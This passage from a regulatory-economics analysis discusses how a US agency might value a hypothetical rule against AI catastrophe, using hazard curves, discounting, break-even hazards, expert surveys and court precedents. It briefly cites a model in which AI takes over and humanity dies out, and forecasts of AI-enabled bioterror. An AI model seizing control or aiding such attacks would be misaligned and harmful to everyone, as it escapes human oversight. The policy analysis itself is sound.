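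The constant rate creates no such deadline. Starting the rule in 2035 reduces the benefits from $42 billion to $22 billion and the costs from $30 billion to $16 billion, so the benefits still exceed the costs. An agency that uses a constant rate will therefore see little harm in a slow rulemaking. But if the danger is concentrated in the early 2030s, the same delay could eliminate most of the benefits.

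Other governments' decisions matter too, because the baseline includes them. The LEAP experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute put the chance of a government restricting an AI release at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. A restriction on one release might have little lasting effect. But suppose some other measure would provide the same protection as the rule from the start of 2034. Only the rule's effects before then would count as benefits. With the risk in the 2030s, the benefits would fall from $157 billion to $70 billion, and under the constant rate they would fall from $42 billion to $18 billion. If the risk came after 2033, the rule would have no benefits.

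### Delay compared with prevention

Some rules would slow AI development without making AI safer at any given stage. Suppose the 10% risk is spread evenly over 2040–2049 because AI passes through its most dangerous stage in those years, and a rule delays AI by three years. The risk moves to 2043–2052. The window probability drops from 7.1% to 4.1%, but the risk by 2100 stays at 10%.

The next table compares this rule with two others. One uses the same three years for safety work that halves the later hazard. The other, from the running example, removes a tenth of the risk in every year without changing the dates. The dollar figures are present values at a 3% discount rate, before subtracting costs.

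| Rule | 2027–2046 | By end of 2100 | Benefits counted to 2046 | Benefits counted to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 10% | – | – |
| Three-year delay only | 4.1% | 10% | $385 billion | $99 billion |
| Three-year delay, later hazard halved | 2.1% | 5.1% | $621 billion | $618 billion |
| A tenth less risk each year | 6.4% | 9% | $86 billion | $116 billion |

The estimated benefits of the pure delay are almost four times as large in an analysis that ends in 2046 as in one that runs to 2100. The shorter analysis includes the risk that the rule removes from 2040 to 2042 but not the risk it adds from 2050 to 2052. Of the shorter analysis's $385 billion in benefits, $286 billion comes from moving risk past the end of the analysis period.

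The remaining $99 billion is a real benefit, because delaying a catastrophe by three years gives everyone who would have died in it three more years of life. How this benefit compares with that of prevention depends heavily on the discount rate. With the analysis extended to 2100 and a 3% rate, the rule that prevents a tenth of catastrophes is worth $116 billion and the delay $99 billion. At 7%, prevention is worth $59 billion and the delay $108 billion, since that rate takes 18% off any loss that comes three years later. An agency could avoid confusing delay with prevention by reporting the probability by 2100 next to the window probability.

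The benefit therefore depends heavily on what companies do with the extra time. In Gan's model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a twelve-month pause at the start of the 18-month climb in capability reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if companies move the computing power for capability research to safety research. Scaled to the running example, that would reduce a 10% risk to 1.2%. However, the model's inputs, including its figure for how productive safety research is, are judgments.

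If safety research produces nothing, some ways of slowing AI development raise the probability of catastrophe in this model. Limiting the share of computing power that goes to capability research raises it by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their research with 21-month-old models raises it by 16.8 points. In both cases AI spends longer at dangerous levels of capability, and nobody learns how to control it in the meantime.

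A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so companies later pass through the dangerous levels in less time. This result depends on the assumption that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If rushing makes an advance more dangerous, the catch-up after a pause could add risk.

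The benefit of a pause also depends on its date. In the basic version of Gan's model, a month of delay with the usual safety effort lowers the total hazard if it comes early but raises it after about month 16. By then, the existing models are already dangerous to operate, and little risk remains for new knowledge to reduce. The best date can be later if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings lose their relevance. If research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of early knowledge is lost by the end, the best time to pause is just after month 9. Waiting until then gives a 27% probability of catastrophe instead of 30%, a modest gain.

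Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) raise a broader objection to delay in *Existential Risk and Growth*. If a dangerous technology already exists, stopping technological progress leaves people exposed to it and postpones the inventions and wealth that could make it safer. Many economic models leave this out by assuming that the world is perfectly safe if technology stops advancing. They conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may be high. In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) note that faster progress can raise the risk in each period while lowering the risk that a catastrophe ever happens, because the world spends less time at each level of technology.

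A rule that slowed AI could lower the probability of catastrophe within an agency's twenty-year analysis period while raising the total probability. The argument is weaker for AI than for technology as a whole, because it assumes an acceleration that affects every sector equally, including safety, whereas a rule on leading AI models could slow capability research without slowing safety research. A pause also adds little exposure if most of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet rather than from today's systems.

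### Where published analyses put the risk

Few economists have estimated the benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe, and those who have make very different assumptions about its timing. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* comes closest to a regulatory analysis. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They calculate a combined risk of 17% over the next hundred years from Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. They spread this risk evenly, which gives 1.85% per decade.

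They acknowledge in a footnote that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones, because the critical period for AI and pandemics could be more than ten years away. They think the likelihood that the world will be better prepared later at least partly offsets this. The results for the doubling curve show that a mistake here could be large.

But Shulman and Thornley's benefit calculation hardly uses the 1.85%. They assume that a $400 billion package of measures would lower the risk over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, each with at least a 5/9 chance of dying in a catastrophe, this would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the benefits would be worth $1.27 trillion if they came immediately. To be conservative, Shulman and Thornley put all the costs at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end. At a 7% discount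 rate, the benefits are then worth $646 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost. If the benefits were spread evenly over the ten years, they would be worth about $890 billion.

Timing within the decade thus can't change Shulman and Thornley's conclusion, but the decade's share of the century's risk could. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of the decade's 1.85% risk. If the measures always removed that share, the package would fail the cost-benefit test at a 7% discount rate whenever the decade's risk was below about 1.15%. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more realistic, which leaves much more room for error. With that reduction, a 3% discount rate and a value of $11.8 million per life, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

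Their result is also less sensitive to the choice of curve because the loss is so large. Five-ninths of the US population at $7 million each comes to almost $1,300 trillion, 64 times the loss assumed in the tables above. With a loss that large, even the curve that doubles every decade would give the hypothetical rule benefits of $168 billion at 3%, well above its cost. The choice of curve is therefore most likely to determine whether benefits exceed costs when the loss is moderate or the rule is expensive. A curve with no risk in the analysis period still gives zero benefits, however large the loss.

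Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that the timing of the risk matters less than its size. In the model, the danger comes at a single moment, and society can spend money until then to lower the risk. The baseline has a 1% risk after ten years, and the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. That share rises to 16.9% if the danger is five years away and falls to 10.2% if it is twenty years away. Halving the baseline risk to 0.5% lowers the best share to 8.3%, and doubling it to 2% raises the share to 23.2%.

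Jones's results differ from the tables above for three reasons. The danger in his model always comes at the end of the spending period, so the calculation always includes all of the risk. He also discounts at about 1% a year, which reduces a benefit in twenty years by only 18%, compared with 74% at a 7% rate. Finally, society has more years to prepare when the danger is further away. Total spending rises with T, from less than one year's GDP over five years to about two years' GDP over twenty, and the remaining risk falls from 0.78% to 0.62%.

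Jones does include one effect of timing that the standard discounting formula lacks. The baseline counts only people who are alive now, and they will have less life left to lose if the catastrophe comes later. Jones values the remaining life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years to live at $10 million, but at $7.5 million ten years later. Shulman and Thornley make a similar adjustment and find that about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people alive in 2025. An agency that uses the same value per death for every year omits this effect, which is reasonable if it also wants to protect people who are not yet born.

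In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) compare immediate and delayed extinction. They imagine a planner who decides whether to allow transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If it goes well, the economy grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If it goes badly, humanity dies out, either as soon as AI takes over or fifty years later, when its goals prove unsuited to new circumstances. The table gives the highest probability of extinction that a planner with realistic risk aversion would accept in each case.

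| Yearly discount rate | Immediate extinction | Extinction after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.35% |
| 3% | 0.28% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 3.3% |

At a 0.2% discount rate, the date of extinction hardly affects how much risk the planner accepts. At 3%, the planner accepts more than four times as much risk if extinction comes fifty years later, and at 5%, twelve times as much. The delayed cases also include a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, which makes little difference. These rates discount people's well-being, whereas a regulatory analysis discounts dollars, so the 3% row isn't an estimate of what Circular A-4 would imply. In both kinds of analysis, though, a higher discount rate makes the assumed date of the catastrophe matter more.

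Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard that rises as the economy grows, which resembles the curve that doubles every decade. That curve gave the hypothetical rule almost no benefits over a twenty-year analysis period. Growiec and Prettner add up well-being over an unlimited future and reach the opposite conclusion. In their main version, the danger never stops growing, so extinction eventually becomes certain, and a planner with the same aversion to risk would essentially never allow the AI.

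## Choosing a curve an agency could defend

An agency could make the same rule look like a bargain or a waste of money by choosing among these curves. It would have to justify its choice to OMB's reviewers, the companies that comment on the proposal, and perhaps a judge. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, has instructions for uncertain risks, but OMB didn't write them with an unprecedented event in mind.

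### What Circular A-4 asks for

Most of the instructions are in Section E, "Treatment of Uncertainty." At a minimum, the agency describes the main uncertainties in words. It can add a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the results with other plausible assumptions, data or methods. The most demanding option is a formal probability analysis, which estimates how likely different levels of benefits and costs are. An agency must do one for any rule with annual economic effects of $1 billion or more, which includes the hypothetical rule because it costs $2 billion a year. In the memo that introduced the 2003 text, OMB listed this requirement among the main changes and warned agencies that it could return a rule because of its regulatory analysis.

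Section E also lets agencies use expert judgment where data are missing, and mentions the Delphi method. If experts disagree too fundamentally for a "scientifically defensible probability distribution," the agency should instead describe the results under several plausible scenarios and give the evidence for each. An agency regulating AI might prefer this exception, but companies could reply that hundreds of experts have already given probabilities. The circular doesn't specify how much disagreement is enough to qualify. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls OMB's guidance on such cases vague, but concedes that decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes.

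Section A, the introduction, covers benefits that an agency can't quantify. If those benefits are likely to be important, the agency should do a threshold or "break-even" analysis to find how small they could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost.

Many agencies do less than this. Robinson (2025) observes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that they often ignore the circular's requirements and that some analyses of major rules contain no quantitative estimate of benefits. The Coast Guard's January 2025 cybersecurity rule for ports and ships costs about $139 million a year. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System*, the Coast Guard said it could not quantify the rule's benefits and described them in words instead. An agency could try the same with AI, but its rule would cost fourteen times as much and attract far more scrutiny.

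### The break-even hazard

A break-even analysis can be applied to the hazard rate itself. If the hazard rate in some year is h, the rule removes a share r of it, and a catastrophe would cause a loss L, then the expected benefit for that year is about h × r × L. Setting this equal to the yearly cost C gives the break-even hazard:

h\* = C / (r × L)

With a cost of $2 billion, a share of 10% and a loss of $20 trillion, the break-even hazard is 0.1% a year. The discount rate drops out because each year's benefit and cost fall in the same year. Allowing for the small chance that the catastrophe has already happened raises the figure to 0.101%.

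The Department of Homeland Security has used this kind of analysis for terrorism, where it also lacks good estimates of the risk. In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, LaTourrette and Willis (2007) calculated how much of the terrorism risk a 2007 proposal on the documents people must show at US land borders had to remove to cover its cost. Using an insurance-industry model's estimate of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion in expected terrorism losses a year, they found that the rule had to remove 7% to 13% of those losses. If the expected loss were half as large, the required percentage would double. The model covered only losses that commercial insurers normally pay for, so the required percentage was probably overstated.

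The table shows both comparisons for the AI rule, using the hazard rates calculated earlier from the constant-rate conversion and from the LEAP experts' answers.

| Forecast | Hazard rate per year | Above 0.1%? | Share the rule must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, 10% by 2100 | 0.142% | Yes | 7% |
| LEAP, rapid progress, to 2030 | 0.25% | Yes | 4% |
| LEAP, rapid progress, 2031–2046 | 0.21% | Yes | 5% |
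| LEAP, slow progress, to 2030 | 0.020% | No | 50% |
| LEAP, slow progress, 2031–2046 | 0.046% | No | 22% |

With this approach, an agency doesn't have to defend a single curve. Officials and commenters only have to judge whether the risk over the next twenty years is above or below 0.1% a year, or about 2% in total. People who disagree about the risk by 2100 may still agree on that.

The test assumes a steady hazard. The curve that doubles every decade has an average hazard of 0.142% through 2100, well above the break-even level of 0.1%, but its hazard doesn't reach that level until about 2072, so the rule fails. If all the risk falls in the 2030s, the hazard is ten times the break-even level for ten years and zero in the other ten. For uneven curves, the agency has to average the yearly probabilities, weighting each year by its discount factor, and compare that average with 0.1%. At a 3%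 discount rate, the average is 0.53% for the 2030s curve and 0.009% for the doubling curve. The agency therefore needs a curve after all, though a rough one is enough.

The result also depends on the rule's effect and the size of the loss, which may be even harder to estimate than the hazard. The next table shows the break-even hazard for other values, including the loss of about $1,300 trillion implied by Shulman and Thornley's assumptions.

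| Share of hazard removed | Loss of $10 trillion | Loss of $20 trillion | Loss of $1,300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.008% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0015% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.03% | 0.0005% |

A rule that removes only 2% of the hazard fails under every forecast in the first table if the loss is $20 trillion, but passes under all of them with the largest loss. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* criticizes Homeland Security's break-even analyses for leaving key assumptions implicit, and an AI agency could easily repeat the mistake by printing "0.1%" without this table. LaTourrette and Willis acknowledge that the method shows what a rule would have to achieve but provides no evidence that the rule will achieve it. A rule that costs over $1 billion a year needs a formal probability analysis, which the break-even hazard can only supplement.

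### Four ways to present the curves

The simplest analysis uses one central curve. This fits the suggested format for the accounting statement in Section G of the circular, which has a column for the agency's primary estimate. The piecewise curve from LEAP's rapid-progress answers would be a reasonable choice for the running example because it matches the 10% total and uses actual forecasts for 2030 and 2050. But a single window probability of 4.2% would look much more certain than it is. Cordes made the same objection to a single default discount rate, and discount rates at least have market data to support them.

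The agency could instead show several curves side by side, as the circular's exception for deep disagreement allows. The rule's net benefits would then range from −$30 billion to +$127 billion at a 3% discount rate. Readers would see how much the result depends on timing, but not whether the agency thinks the rule is worth its cost. Officials could also sway readers by adding or leaving out an extreme curve, even without saying which curve they believed.

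A weighted average of the curves gives a single answer without discarding the disagreement among them. Section E supports this option, since it says that the average or expected value is usually the best estimate and that agencies should generally assume society is risk-neutral. With equal weights on the six curves compared earlier, the rule's net benefits are about $24 billion. Without the curve that puts all the risk in the 2030s, they fall to $4 billion. If the average included only that curve and the one with all the risk in the 2050s, the rule would pass as long as the 2030s curve had a weight of at least 19%. Equal weights on all six curves give the 2030s curve about 17%, which is nearly enough to decide the result by itself.

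Weights from a survey would be easier to defend, but LEAP's published results don't quite supply them. If the agency weighted the three scenarios by the experts' predicted shares, despite doubts about reading them as probabilities, the outcome would still depend on the missing forecast of risk under moderate progress. If that risk equals the slow-progress figure, the average over the period is 0.08% a year and the rule fails. If it is halfway between the slow and rapid figures, the average is 0.12% and the rule passes.

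The last option is to lengthen the analysis, or at least to report the risk after 2046 on a separate line. The constant rate puts 2.8 percentage points of the 10% inside the period and 7.2 after it, while the doubling curve puts 0.2 inside and 9.8 after. A reader who saw both figures would not mistake a low risk within the period for a low total risk, or mistake delaying a catastrophe past 2046 for preventing it. But the agency can't say much about a rule's costs or effects in 2070, so it can't include the later risk in its calculation of net benefits, and officials in a hurry may skip the separate line.

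For a rule this expensive, an agency would probably do best to use a weighted average of the curves as its primary estimate and the separate curves as the range. It would report the break-even hazard beside that estimate and the later risk on a separate line. The weights would then be the weakest part of the analysis, but the agency could rely on them less by asking experts directly about the years it needs.

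### Asking experts for a yearly risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on epidemics, mentioned earlier for its annual figures, is the closest model. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants then answered again assuming that AI had gained certain abilities, and again assuming that certain safeguards were in place.

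A regulatory analysis needs estimates of the risk both with and without the proposed measures. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure fell to 0.4% if AI companies also blocked attempts to bypass their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, these measures would remove about two thirds of the risk in that scenario. The survey estimates both the underlying risk and the effect of measures on it, which the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes as hard to establish for security rules. But it doesn't estimate the effect of each measure separately, so an agency that controlled only one would have to ask experts about that measure alone.

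The experts were much worse at predicting AI's progress. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts estimated the annual risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached that level. An agency that had used the lower figure because the ability seemed years away would have understated the experts' view of the risk by a factor of five.

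Later evidence suggested the opposite. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters about a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with access to AI models to complete the three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

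In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Asking for an annual risk removes the need to guess a forecaster's timing, but forecasters still disagree about the size of the risk. The agency should also ask for the individual answers, since it needs their mean.

For AI catastrophe, periods of about five years are probably better than single years, because the probabilities are larger and easier to judge. The question could read as follows.

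> An "AI catastrophe" is an event in which AI systems, or people using them, directly cause at least two million deaths in the United States within five years. It begins on the day of the first of those deaths. Assume that the United States never adopts the attached rule, but allow for any other laws, company policies and safety research that you expect.
>
> (a) What is the probability that an AI catastrophe begins in 2027–2030?
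>
> (b) If none has begun by the end of 2030, what is the probability that one begins in 2031–2035? Please answer the same question for 2036–2040 and 2041–2046, each time assuming that none has begun before that period.
>
> (c) Please answer (a) and (b) again, assuming that the attached rule takes effect on 1 January 2027.
>
> (d) For each period, how many deaths in the United States would you expect an AI catastrophe that begins in that period to cause?

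Two million deaths at $10 million each come to $20 trillion, the loss in the running example. That is the smallest loss that counts, so the agency needs part (d) to find the average loss. Part (c) gives the rule's effect. The assumption about other laws keeps the answers close to a regulatory baseline, and the starting date avoids the ambiguity about timing in LEAP's question.

Details like these can change what an answer means. On 12 June 2026, two days after LEAP's ninth wave closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a government restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models, though many people would have called it a restriction.

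Suppose an expert's answers to (a) and (b) are 0.4%, 1%, 1.5% and 1.2%. The hazard rates for the four periods are then 0.10%, 0.20%, 0.30% and 0.20% a year. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe through 2046 is 0.996 × 0.99 × 0.985 × 0.988, so the window probability is 4.0%. The expert should see this total before confirming the answers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends further help for experts who aren't used to probabilities, including short calibration exercises and discussions in which superforecasters question the experts' reasons.

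A federal agency that asks ten or more people outside the government the same questions generally needs OMB's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Robinson thinks the government should make that approval much easier to get. An agency in a hurry could use a survey by an independent institute instead, though it would have less control over the wording of the questions.

### Choosing a curve to get the wanted result

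Officials could choose an early curve if they want the rule and a late one if they don't, and nothing in the mathematics prevents this. The agency could limit it by publishing its method before it surveys the experts. The published method would include the event definition, how the agency will recruit experts, the rule for combining their answers, and how it will draw the curve.

Choosing the curve in advance works much better with new forecasts than with old ones. LEAP's answers are already public, so an official who commits to a piecewise curve through them already knows that it will give a window probability of 4.2%. Even with a new survey, officials could recruit experts whose views they already know. An outside body could choose the panel, but someone would still have to decide how many AI safety researchers, economists and skeptics to include.

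Some flexibility is also desirable. Robinson singles out the circular's warning that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula" as one of its most important sentences. If AI advanced sharply between the survey and the final rule, an agency that stuck to its formula would be using figures it no longer believed. The agency could instead report the result of the original method first, then any adjustment and the reasons for it.

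Publishing the code would let critics replace the agency's assumptions with their own. For example, readers can change the six parameters of the model in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) using an online calculator. The report estimates that AI able to coach people in both laboratory work and attack planning would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths, or about $100 billion in damage, each year. Six experts and five superforecasters supplied their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without such AI and 0.6% with it. The estimate is still imprecise, since Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. But a company that disputed it could point to the parameter it thought was wrong and show how much changing it affected the result.

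The agency should also commit to dates for updating the curve. Experts provide new probabilities twice a year for the terrorism model that LaTourrette and Willis used. For AI, the agency could repeat its survey every year and promise to reconsider the rule if the average hazard stayed below the break-even level in two surveys in a row. Even then, companies couldn't recover what they had already spent on compliance, and changing a final rule normally takes another rulemaking.

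### Whether a court would accept the estimate

Executive Order 12866 doesn't allow anyone to sue an agency for violating it, so a court would not enforce Circular A-4 directly. It would review the rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary or capricious decisions. In *National Association of Home Builders v. EPA* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington said a serious flaw in a cost-benefit analysis can make a rule unreasonable if the agency relied on that analysis, although it upheld the EPA's rule.

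The agency would first need legal authority for the rule, whatever hazard curve it chose. In January 2026, the same court upheld emergency cybersecurity requirements against a challenge by the operator of Spokane's airport because Congress had given the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) the power to issue them (Bloomberg Law, *TSA Defeats Spokane Airport Board's Cybersecurity Rule Challenge*, 2026).

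Even if the agency's authority were clear, a company could argue that a surveyed probability of an unprecedented event is speculation. Its best precedent might be the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted workplace exposure to benzene from ten parts per million to one. It assumed that no level was safe, but never showed that the existing limit posed a significant risk. The Court struck down the new limit. The plurality said the agency could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientific thought supported them, and it did not demand precise numbers. The decision interpreted a workplace safety law, so it would not bind an AI agency acting under a different statute. But it suggests that an agency is safer giving an uncertain estimate than merely asserting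 that advanced AI is dangerous.

*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983) is more favorable to agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation, although nobody had yet built a permanent storage site. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption, partly because the Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and made cautious assumptions elsewhere. The Court held that judges should defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A company challenging an AI rule would answer that the agency was relying mainly on opinions, while the Commission could draw on physics and engineering.

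Uncertainty doesn't justify counting a risk as zero either. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), another appeals court rejected fuel economy standards because the agency had given no value to lower carbon emissions, which the agency defended by saying that estimates varied too widely. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts, holding that an agency can't justify its decision just by citing "substantial uncertainty." A later administration that replaced an early curve with a late one to repeal an AI rule would likewise have to explain the change.

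Courts don't usually require an agency to pick the best study, but they do expect it to explain its choice. In *Southwest Airlines Co. v. Transp. Sec. Admin* (2011), as summarized by Justia, TSA relied on its own consultant's report instead of one the airlines had submitted. The court upheld the choice because TSA had reviewed the airlines' report and explained in letters that the report's data were limited and its methods too simple. If an AI agency rejects a hazard curve submitted by companies, it should likewise explain what is wrong with that curve.

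The agency would also have to give them the chance to submit one. In *City of Billings v. TSA* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., vacated a security requirement for airports because TSA had not followed the required rulemaking procedure. Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More* adds that the court delayed the ruling's effect so TSA could issue the requirement properly. An AI agency that cited national security and kept its hazard curve secret could lose its rule for the same reason, without the court considering whether 0.1% a year was a reasonable estimate.
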